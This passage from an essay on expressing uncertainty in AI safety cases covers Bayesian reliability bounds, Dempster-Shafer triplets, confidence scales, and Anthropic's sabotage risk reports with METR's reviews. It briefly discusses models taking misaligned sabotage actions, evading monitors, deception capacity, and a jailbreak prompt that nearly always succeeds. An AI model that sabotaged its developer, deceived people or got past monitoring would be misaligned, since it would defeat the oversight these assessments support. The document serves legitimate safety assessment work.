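However long the tests continue, the figure never falls below 0.05%, because the expert has said nothing about lower rates. This weakens the claim that the figure reflects the amount of testing. For an expert who starts out 99% sure, the same calculation gives 0.056% for system A and 0.050% for system B, so a hundredfold difference in testing barely changes the result. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the expert also state how likely the system is to have no faults. If the same expert is 90% sure that it has none, 100 clean tests bring the figure down to 0.008%. The suggestion is meant for simple software that engineers have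 checked by formal proof, and it is hard to see who could justify such confidence in a language model.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The worst-case rule grew into a family of methods called conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only the beliefs that evidence supports, such as "80% confident that the rate is below 0.0001". The method then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic conclusion.

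Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars, and extended it to cover tests with some failures. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ, before road testing, that the rate is no more than ε, and the safety case needs it to be below a looser limit p. After n clean tests, confidence that the rate is below p is at least:

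θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

This probability clearly reflects how much each system was tested. If the assessor starts with an 80% belief in a rate below 0.0001 and the limit is 0.001, system A's 60 clean tests raise their confidence only from 80% to 81%, while system B's 6,000 raise it to 99.9%.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues use the same reasoning in a safety case for deep neural networks. Evidence from design, training and verification gives a starting confidence, and trouble-free operation then increases it. They replace the idea of perfection with the weaker idea that a network may have no errors left that better design or training could remove. Some errors would still remain because, for instance, people disagree about how to label an image.

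Caution of this kind can require far more testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, set a target of a 99% chance that software would handle its next 46 demands without failure. With a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate and used the worst-case prior consistent with them, which raised the requirement to 46,861. The uniform prior had reduced the required testing by nine-tenths by assuming a smooth distribution that no one had evidence for. They also stress that caution depends on the claim, since the worst prior for one claim is generally not the worst for another.

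The records must also be detailed enough to distinguish types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can override a car's driving software. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records one failure without its type, enough failure-free operation afterwards restores the assessor's confidence. But if the log includes the type and the assessor has set a minimum only for the combined failure rate, that confidence can never recover. This is because the assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that makes only one kind of error, and a single error of the other kind rules that monitor out. The less detailed log therefore supports a claim that the more detailed one would not. Setting a separate minimum rate for each type of failure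 solves the problem, provided the assessor can justify those minimums.

Bayesian methods can also reuse some evidence when conditions change. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car moves to an area with fewer adverse situations. After 200 clean tests in the new area, confidence in its safety is at least 84.4% if there were no tests in the old area and about 89.9% if there were 1,000. Confidence levels off beyond 1,000 old tests because the starting beliefs limit how much they can contribute. This approach gives old evidence more credit than R-BED's default rules do, but it requires the assessor to quantify how the new conditions compare with the old.

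### Many uses, and the value of another test

Howard's argument is about a single occurrence, and an AI system may answer millions of requests. Compare a system whose failure rate is known to be 0.0001 with one that has a 1% chance of a rate of 0.01 and otherwise never fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is 0.0001 for both. Over many demands they are very different:

| | Rate known to be 0.0001 | 1% chance of a rate of 0.01, otherwise zero |
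|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure on the next demand | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Average number of failures in 10,000 demands | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failure in 10,000 demands | 37% | 99% |
| Typical number of failures, if there are any | 1 or 2 | about 100 |
| Chance of failure on the next demand after 500 clean tests | 0.0001 | 0.0000007 |

Which system is preferable depends on the harm. If one failure would be a disaster and further failures would add little, the uncertain system is much better. If an organisation could withstand a failure or two but not a hundred, the system with the known rate is safer. The shared figure of 0.0001 is enough to compare the two systems only when each failure adds the same amount of harm.

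For the same reason, nobody should treat the single figure as a known rate when estimating the chance of a long run without failure. Doing so for System A, with its figure of 1.6%, would give it about a 1 in 11 million chance of answering 1,000 more requests without a failure. The full calculation with a uniform prior gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) for m further requests, which is 61/1,061, or nearly 6%. Bishop and colleagues also warn against this shortcut. It is at least cautious about clean runs, since uncertainty about the rate can only make them more likely than the average rate implies, but it hides the possibility of a large cluster of failures.

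Aviation shows one way to cope with a very large number of future uses. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, while flight tests before certification might number only a thousand, so no regulator could have evidence in advance for the type's whole lifetime. Confidence about the first six months with a small fleet is enough to start, and that experience can then help justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

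The two systems in the table also differ in what testers could still learn. More tests of the system with the known rate would not change its estimated chance of failure. For the system with the uncertain rate, 500 clean tests would cut that estimate by a factor of about 150, and one failure would raise it by a factor of 100.

Suppose, for illustration, that deployment for 10,000 requests earns $50,000 and each failure costs $10,000. Both systems have an expected profit of $40,000, so a developer using only the single figure would deploy either one. But if the uncertain system is the bad one, deploying it loses about $950,000. Running 500 tests first would expose a bad system 99.3% of the time. Given the chance that the system is bad, the tests are worth about $9,400 before their cost, while testing the system whose rate is known is worth nothing. Keynes found no clear principle for when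 to stop gathering evidence. Decision theory's rule is to stop when the next test costs more than it can be expected to save, but the developer cannot apply this rule with the single figure alone.

### Reporting the whole distribution

Bayesians reply that the single figure summarises a distribution, and that a developer should report the full distribution whenever more than one decision is at stake. After clean tests and with a uniform prior, the distribution for system B's failure rate has a mean of 0.017%, with 95% of the belief below 0.05%. For system A, the mean is 1.6% and the 95% limit is 4.8%. These limits almost match the classical upper bounds, but they are degrees of belief about the failure rate itself. A reader can use the distribution to work out the chance of a long clean run, the risk of a cluster of failures and the value of further tests.

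The same approach can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), models answer each prompt several times, and the analysis gives a distribution for the rate of safe answers on the worst prompt as well as for the average rate. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, there was a 90% probability that for at least one prompt, the model answered safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker using that prompt would succeed on almost every attempt.

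*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calculates distributions for separate kinds of task and combines them according to how often users need each. Separating the tasks matters because performance can be very uneven. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another, so a single figure for reading would mislead most users. The method assumes that each task begins in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents that carry memory between tasks.

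Reporting a distribution loses the simplicity of a single number. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, asks that any reliability claim state both the level of reliability and the strength of the evidence for it, which is close to what Peirce wanted in the 1870s. The distribution still depends on the prior. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let assessors state a prior loosely, for example as an expected success rate between 80% and 90%, with the weight of 30 to 100 past observations. They then run the calculation across the whole range and report an envelope of distributions, whose width shows how much the answer depends on beliefs that the assessors could not state precisely.

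## Stating ignorance as a separate quantity

Many readers of a safety case would struggle to interpret an envelope of distributions. A simpler option is for the developer to report three numbers that add up to one: the support for a claim, the support against it, and ignorance, which is the share that the evidence leaves open. The mathematics comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer extended in a 1976 book.

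Ordinary probability cannot represent the third number, because any probability not assigned to a claim goes to its opposite. *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Sentz and Ferson, 2002) gives the example of a system failure that any of three components could have caused. An expert on component A puts the probability that A caused the failure at 0.3 and knows nothing about B or C. An analyst who needs a full set of probabilities might split the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B and C 0.35 each with no evidence for those figures. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the analyst can assign the 0.7 to "B or C" as a pair without dividing it between them.

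### A die with three hidden faces

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the theory with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, and the other three are hidden. How likely is a star on the next roll?

In the theory, belief counts only the evidence in favour. One face certainly has a star, so belief in a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the evidence against. Two faces are certainly blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to name a probability might say 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has a star. Lohn writes the support for a star, the support against it and the ignorance as a triplet, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Plausibility is the first number plus the third. If someone revealed the hidden faces, ignorance would fall to zero,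 and belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

Lohn's real subject is expert forecasts of AI catastrophe. In one forecasting study, a group worried about AI put the probability of human extinction from it by 2100 at 0.25. If C is the support for catastrophe and N the support against, Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), and very different triplets then give the same 0.25:

| Triplet | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
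|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert who gives the first triplet claims to know everything relevant and finds catastrophe fairly implausible. One who gives the second has almost no evidence either way, so can rule out almost nothing. A government might prepare for a known risk in the first case and pay for research in the second.

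Triplets can also show what a disagreement is about. Sceptics in the same study gave a probability of 0.001, which is 250 times lower than the worried group's. Lohn points out that both groups could still have the same belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the worried group. They would then differ only over the case against catastrophe and how much anyone knows. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the forecasters for their triplets. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

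### Triplets from test counts

A safety case usually has more to go on than expert opinion. Subjective logic, which Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, is a version of the theory that can build the triplet from test results. With r successes and s failures:

belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

The claim here is that the system will handle the next request safely. Uncertainty is 1 before any tests and falls as tests accumulate, whatever their results. The 2 is a convention, and a larger constant would make uncertainty fall more slowly.

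| Test results | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 60 (system A) | 0.968 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 0 failures in 6,000 (system B) | 0.9997 | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 1 failure in 100 | 0.971 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 100 failures in 10,000 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.0002 |

The values in the last column differ by a factor of about a hundred between A and B. They also differ between the two systems that failed 1% of their tests, even though those systems have almost the same disbelief.

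A's 0.032 is an upper bound on its failure rate at a confidence level of only about 86%, because a system that fails on 3.2% of requests would still pass 60 tests about 14% of the time. The 95% bound is 4.9%. Sentz and Ferson say that the true probability lies between belief and plausibility, which would make 0.032 the highest possible failure rate. Jøsang denies that belief functions can set such limits, and the test counts support Jøsang's view.

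Readers who need one probability have to decide what to do with the uncertainty. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, adds a share of it to the belief, usually half when there are two outcomes. For A and B this gives failure probabilities of 1.6% and 0.017%, the same as a uniform prior. Lohn's formula leaves the uncertainty out, so it would give both systems a failure probability of zero, which is the observed failure rate. For Lohn's own example, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], Jøsang's method gives 0.499 and Lohn's gives 0.25.

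Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues (2014), in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?*, object that there are many ways to make this conversion and no consensus on the best. They also call the third number redundant, since the other two determine it. Reporting all three does no harm and saves the reader a subtraction. The lack of an agreed conversion matters more, so a developer who gives both a triplet and a probability should state the formula that connects them.

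### Two thousand cones and a doubt about the data

Like the upper bound on the failure rate, this uncertainty depends on the number of tests, not on whether they resemble real use.

Herd and Heinemann (2026) met this problem in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, with software that detects traffic cones for a car approaching roadworks. In testing, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formulas give a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The researchers thought their uncertainty was larger than that, partly because they knew too little about the quality of the dataset, so they added more by hand, but they give no rule for how much to add.

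Lohn uses a simple discount for the same purpose. An analyst who considers an expert only 30% reliable multiplies the support for and against a claim by 0.3 and moves the rest to ignorance, so that [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The size of the discount can matter far more than the number of tests. If Herd and Heinemann had discounted their result by 10%, the uncertainty would have risen from 0.0008 to 0.10, as though they had tested about 18 cones instead of 2,440. The same discount would leave system A with an uncertainty of 0.13 and system B with 0.10, so the hundredfold difference between them would almost disappear.

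That is a reasonable result if there is a 10% doubt about whether either set of tests represents real use, because more tests of the same kind wouldn't remove that doubt. But the discount is a judgement, while a reader can check the counts. Once a developer has merged them, a reader who sees an uncertainty of 0.10 can't tell whether to ask for more tests or for better ones. The developer should therefore report the triplet calculated from the counts alone, and state the discount and the reason for it separately.

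The cone detector also shows how easily one can attach a triplet to the wrong claim. A belief of 0.956 is about right for the claim that the detector will find the next cone, but a safety case more often claims that the detector finds at least some required share of cones. If the 2,440 tests are a fair sample, the share is almost certainly between 90% and 98%. Belief in the safety case's claim should then be close to 1 if the required share is 90%, and close to 0 if it is 98%.

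Herd and Heinemann then updated the triplet while the car drove in a simulator. They divided the drive into windows of ten frames and recorded a violation whenever the software missed at least half the cones within range. Belief rose slowly over windows without violations, but a violation immediately moved some of it into disbelief. They deliberately made this penalty larger than Bayes' theorem would make it. A Bayesian update would add the new failures to the old counts and barely change a belief based on thousands of tests. A prompt alarm is useful to a safety manager, but the larger penalty means that the later triplets no longer just summarize the evidence.

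Subjective logic can express doubt about the argument as well as the tests. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) attach a separate judgement to each step from evidence to claim. In their worked example, even complete belief in every piece of evidence leaves an uncertainty of 0.14 in the top-level claim, all of which comes from these steps. They acknowledge that few practitioners have adopted such methods and that the calculation assumes independent evidence, which real cases often lack because several measurements use the same dataset. Graydon and Holloway, who critique quantified confidence in general, doubt that the resulting numbers deserve trust.

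### When the evidence conflicts

Safety cases often have to combine evidence from several sources. Dempster's rule, the theory's original method, multiplies each share of support from one source by each share from the other. The product counts as support if the two shares agree, or if only one of them represents ignorance. If they contradict each other, the product counts as conflict. The rule then discards the conflict and scales up the remaining products so that they add up to one.

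The best-known objection is an example that Lotfi Zadeh published in 1984. Two doctors examine a patient. The first gives meningitis a probability of 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and a brain tumour 0.01. Sentz and Ferson work through the combination:

| First doctor | Second doctor | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, 0.99 | Concussion, 0.99 | 0.9801 | Conflict |
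| Meningitis, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0099 | Conflict |
| Tumour, 0.01 | Concussion, 0.99 | 0.0099 | Conflict |
| Tumour, 0.01 | Tumour, 0.01 | 0.0001 | Tumour |

The conflict adds up to 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999, which gives a belief of 1 in a tumour, even though both doctors thought a tumour very unlikely.

Defenders reply that the inputs are at fault. The first doctor gave concussion no support and left nothing for ignorance, which amounts to saying that concussion is impossible, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both are completely reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left. Ordinary probability gives the same result because, as Lohn notes, Dempster's rule matches Bayes' theorem when neither source assigns any weight to ignorance. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap--Dunn logic* (2022) also traces the odd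 result to the assumption that the experts are 100% reliable.

A very small allowance for error fixes the example. If each doctor is 99% reliable and the other 1% goes to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion a belief of about 0.49 each and a tumour about 0.015. *Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for the R package dst, gets a similar result by treating each doctor as having considered only two diseases and assuming that at least one doctor is right. "Meningitis or concussion" then comes out about 50 times as plausible as a tumour.

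*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to discounting the sources as an "ad-hoc mechanism" applied after the rule has already given a bad answer. This is a fair warning for safety case writers, who should set the discounts before seeing how they affect the conclusion. *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST benchmark problem* (2024) describes cases in which the second doctor's opinion has no effect, even when the conflict is small. Suppose the first doctor puts 0.9 on meningitis and 0.1 on "meningitis or concussion", while the second puts 0.9 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.1 on a tumour. Dempster's rule returns the first doctor's opinion unchanged. In a safety case, a reviewer's minority warning could be lost in the same way if a colleague had ruled out the possibility it raised.

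Yager's rule, a later alternative, counts the conflict as ignorance instead of discarding it. In Zadeh's example, it gives a tumour a belief of 0.0001 and leaves 0.9999 as ignorance. This represents the two doctors' disagreement more accurately, but gives little help in diagnosing the patient.

How much the choice of rule matters depends on how much ignorance the sources admitted to begin with. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and reads the rest of their opinion in three ways:

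| Reading of the remaining 85% and 80% | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | [0.32, 0, 0.68] | [0.32, 0, 0.68] |
| All support against | [0.042, 0.958, 0] | [0.03, 0.68, 0.29] |
| All support against, with experts 30% reliable | [0.078, 0.419, 0.503] | [0.076, 0.408, 0.516] |

The rules differ noticeably only in the middle row, where neither expert admits any ignorance. Changing how the remainder is interpreted has a much larger effect, moving belief from about 0.03 to 0.32. Asking the experts what they meant would therefore help more than choosing a better rule.

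Both rules also assume the sources are independent. If two reviewers studied the same 60 tests, combining their opinions by either rule would count the tests twice. For such cases, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average. For the two experts in the bottom row, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], with no less ignorance than either expert had alone. Lohn accepts that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming of the approach.

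### Whether a distribution already says this

Bayesians make the more basic objection that a probability distribution over the failure rate already shows how much is unknown. They are right about triplets that come straight from test counts. Herd and Heinemann explain that each such triplet corresponds to one distribution, which with the usual settings is the posterior from a uniform prior. They defend subjective logic as a convenient way to display uncertainty and carry it through an argument, and they don't claim that probability theory can't represent it.

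When there are other doubts, the distribution can hold information that the triplet loses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that system B's tests reveal nothing about real use. A Bayesian can represent this as a 90% chance that the tests are sound and a 10% chance that the failure rate could be anything. B then has about a 77% chance of getting through its next 1,000 requests without a failure. A 10% discount in subjective logic gives the same 5% chance of failure on the next request, but the resulting triplet corresponds to a system with only about 18 clean tests, which would have about a 2% chance of getting through 1,000 requests. The triplet therefore can't distinguish a system that is probably excellent but whose tests may be uninformative from one that has hardly been tested.

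Lohn argues that distributions impose a structure, such as a uniform or bell-shaped curve, that the evidence rarely justifies. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, make a stronger case against them, using the example of two satellites that may collide. Operators estimate the satellites' paths from tracking data and calculate the probability of a collision. Beyond a certain point, worse data lowers this probability, because it spreads the estimate over so much space that the positions that would mean a collision make up only a tiny part of it. When the uncertainty in the distance is ten times the satellites' combined size, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss, even if they are on a collision course.

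Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve this. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold has no chance of detecting a coming collision unless the uncertainty is below 170 metres. They attribute this to the rule that probabilities must add up to one, which means that any belief not assigned to "collision" must be assigned to "no collision". A separate number for ignorance would allow some belief to be assigned to neither.

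The theorem states that any ordinary continuous distribution will, with high probability, give strong support to some false claim. The proof uses the claim that the true value lies outside a very narrow range around it. That claim is false, but it gets a high probability because the range is so narrow. According to the paper, analysts have to check in each application whether anyone cares about the claims affected.

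For a claim such as "the failure rate is below 0.1%", the problem mostly doesn't arise. The dangerous region covers every rate from 0.1% to 100%, so a more spread-out distribution puts more probability on danger. With a uniform prior, the probability that the rate is above 0.1% is 99.9% before any tests, 94% after system A's 60 tests and 0.2% after system B's 6,000. The satellite problem would return if testers knew that a system had one serious weakness and had to estimate which kind of request triggered it. The less they knew, the lower the probability they would calculate for any particular kind.

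## Graded words for confidence, kept apart from likelihood

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case is hard to quantify. Besides test results, a developer may have a red team's written findings, a survey of its own researchers, experience with earlier models, and an argument about what training is likely to have produced. Nobody knows how many passed tests a staff survey should count for, so any formula that combines the two relies on a made-up weight. A safety case can instead use words, with one scale for how likely the harm is and another for how strong the evidence for that judgement is.

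On this approach, both developers might write that a failure on the next request is very unlikely, but A's developer would state low confidence and B's would state high confidence. Suppose a reviewer then finds that all of B's 6,000 requests were in English. B's developer can lower the confidence to medium, give the language gap as the reason, and leave the likelihood unchanged. A discount in subjective logic would merge the gap and the test count into one figure.

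### Scales from climate science, intelligence and medicine

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, set out its scales in a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues. Authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement behind it as low, medium or high. They use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same ratings.

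Authors can also attach a likelihood word, which stands for a fixed range of probability. The panel's 2005 guidance blurred the two scales by defining "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. In the 2010 note, the panel dropped those odds and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), whose 2015 version also gives percentages for likelihood words. It treats confidence separately, basing it on the quality and quantity of the sources and on how well the analyst understands the topic. To prevent confusion, it forbids analysts from using a confidence level and a likelihood word in the same sentence.

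| Likelihood word (IPCC / ICD 203) | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" in an American intelligence report but "unlikely" in a climate report. If a safety case uses these words without citing whose definitions apply, readers have to guess which probabilities the words stand for.

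Medicine has the most explicit rules for lowering confidence. Under GRADE, which many writers of clinical guidelines use, reviewers estimate a treatment's effect and then separately grade the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for any of five reasons: a risk of bias in the studies, inconsistent results, indirectness, imprecision, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can also raise the grade of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

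Two of those reasons match problems with AI tests. Imprecision is the problem with system A. Indirectness means that the people or treatments studied differ from those the guideline is for. Tests run only in English are similarly indirect evidence about a system used in Welsh. GRADE has no rules for AI, but a developer could copy its practice of giving a reason for every downgrade. A reader who learns that confidence is "moderate, marked down for indirectness" knows to ask for more realistic tests.

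The likelihood scales transfer less well. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, and ICD 203's percentages stop at 1%. At a million requests a day, a system that fails once in 200 requests would fail about 5,000 times a day, and one that fails once in 2 million would fail about once every two days, yet both would be "exceptionally unlikely" to fail on the next request. Developers therefore need to define their own lower bands before they rate anything.

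### How readers interpret the two scales

Putting likelihood and confidence on separate scales achieves little if readers combine them anyway. Irwin and Mandel (2023) tested whether readers do this in *Communicating Uncertainty in National Security Intelligence*, with 481 people in one experiment, including 41 intelligence analysts, and 624 in another. Participants translated likelihood and confidence words into numbers, giving a best estimate and its lower and upper limits. Changing the confidence word shifted the estimate more than it changed the width of the range, whereas it would mainly have changed the width if participants had treated confidence as a separate quantity. Both analysts and non-experts made this mistake.

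The likelihood words caused trouble too. When participants did other tasks between the questions about the best estimate and its limits, about a quarter of the analysts and over half of the non-experts gave inconsistent figures for "likely" and "unlikely". Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative than words. Most non-experts also preferred numbers, while the analysts were about evenly split.

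Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) ran a larger study of the IPCC's likelihood words, in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to each word brought their interpretations closer to the official definitions and helped them tell the words apart.

Neither study used safety cases, but both count against relying on a key at the back of the document. They give weaker support for replacing words with numbers altogether, because the original difficulty was that nobody could justify the numbers. A developer can print the range beside each likelihood word. Confidence words have no such range, so the developer has to give the reason for the grade instead. "Low confidence, because we ran only 60 tests" is harder to misread as a statement about the failure rate than "low confidence" alone.

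### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic's risk reports show how one AI developer uses graded words. The first was an exercise described in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would take misaligned actions of their own (actions contrary to their developer's intentions) that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

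They were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They found these two supporting claims reassuring but insufficient, so they also analysed individual pathways to harm. In their summary, they attach no confidence word to the overall rating and define neither "very low" nor "moderately".

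These gaps make the rating hard to interpret. Suppose "moderately confident" means 80% and the two claims would fail independently. Then there is a 4% chance that both are false. Few people would call a 4% chance of catastrophe very low, so much of the assurance would have to come from the analysis of pathways. If the phrase means 95%, the chance falls to 0.25% and that analysis matters much less. The reader can't tell how much of the assurance comes from each part of the argument.

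Bowman and colleagues called the document a risk report because "safety case" might imply that they were arguing for a level of risk fixed in advance, when they meant to describe the level they found. The distinction is fair, but it leaves "very low" without a definition or a threshold to compare it with.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report before publication. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) marks each major claim separately for analytical rigour, adequacy of information, and whether METR agrees with it. Analytical rigour means that the reasoning supports the claim and the argument's strength is stated accurately. A problem with rigour or information is "critical" only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion.

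| Claims reviewed | Number | Agreement | Claims with a non-critical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusions | 3 | Agree with all 3 | 1 |
| Claims about pathways to harm | 10 | Agree with all 10 | 2 |
| General claims about the model | 3 | Agree with 1, mostly agree with 2 | 2 |

None of the 16 claims had a critical problem. But the most important one, that the model's contribution to catastrophic risk was very low, had non-critical problems with both its reasoning and its information. METR thought some conclusions about the model's tendencies and the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident, in part because a claim about the model's limited capacity for deception did not specify which tasks it covered. This made METR slightly less confident in the overall rating, but METR still agreed with it.

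METR also advised future reports to identify the critical evidence, a request that intelligence analysts and guideline writers would recognise. Critical evidence is evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be different or wrong, and a rating word can't show which evidence that is. Anthropic had cited several kinds of evidence for each general claim, and METR found it unclear how much each kind mattered.

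METR's wording shows the problem with undefined grades. METR agrees in its executive summary that the risk is "low", and in its detailed assessment that it is "very low". The difference had no consequences in 2025, but ten months later Anthropic's rating changed from one of these grades to the other.

### Four ratings in February 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under a new version of the company's safety policy. It rated four kinds of catastrophic risk, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6 for most of them:

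| Kind of risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research and development | "Very low" |
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Only the last row comments on the state of the evidence. It gives the level of risk first and the doubt second, much as the two-scale approach recommends, and the report explains that this threat is inherently uncertain. The other three rows have no word for confidence. Readers could easily assume those ratings were firm, but it is equally possible that nobody had graded the evidence.

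Neither the executive summary nor the passage that assigns the sabotage rating gives a probability for "very low" or "negligible". The executive summary also calls all four risks "low", although three are graded "very low" or "very low but not negligible", so "low" is both a grade and a loose description of every grade in the table.

Anthropic was more exact about what the ratings measure. For sabotage, it uses the same words to rate both the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' systems and the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. It helps that the report gives the rating for each, because the two could differ a great deal if a model adds little risk to an already dangerous situation.

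The sabotage section also contains something close to a scale for strength of support. It lists eight pathways to harm and grades each mitigating factor as weak, moderate or strong, according to how much it adds to the company's overall assurance about that pathway. The model's probable lack of inclination to cause the harm is graded strong for three pathways and moderate for five. Monitoring and related safeguards are graded moderate for five and weak for three. One pathway is supported by only one moderate factor and one weak one.

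These grades are more useful to a reviewer than "very low" alone, because they show where the argument is weak. But the summary table has no rating for each pathway and no rule for combining the factors. The reader therefore has to accept or reject as a whole the judgement that a moderate factor and a weak one are together enough for "very low".

The report does name the evidence its rating depends on most. It describes four things as "load-bearing" for most pathways: expectations formed before training, the alignment findings (results of tests for unwanted goals and behaviour), the safeguards, and the limits of the model's capabilities. Anthropic accepts that a substantial change to any one of these could raise the risk substantially. It also admits to gaps, including that it had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end. METR had asked for this kind of statement the previous October.

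How precisely a developer describes its evidence can matter as much as the rating. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and corrected it three days later to clarify that a red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. A reader judging how far to trust the monitoring would learn more from that correction than from a change between "moderate" and "high".

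### Agreement for other reasons

METR reviewed two parts of this work in the spring of 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's rating both times, but based this partly on evidence from outside the reports.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covers a standalone document nearly identical to the February report's sabotage section. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. The assessment had missed some low-severity misbehaviour, so METR thought there might be more of the same kind.

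The review added that METR was more confident because Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of capability. This resembles a clean result, but there is no count of relevant occasions from which to calculate a bound, and a few weeks of use provide little evidence about harm that takes time to appear.

The May review, which covered the February report's section on automated research and development, was much more critical. The threat in that section is that AI models could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power or create further dangers. METR did not think the section adequately supported its "very low" rating. It criticised part of the evidence, a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle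 to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that matters more in a small sample.

METR also found a gap in the argument. The section considered whether the model could fully automate research, but a model could speed up research substantially before then. A larger and better survey on full automation would not have closed this gap, which is the same kind of fault as the lost days between stages in the seven-day claim.

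Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this" and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

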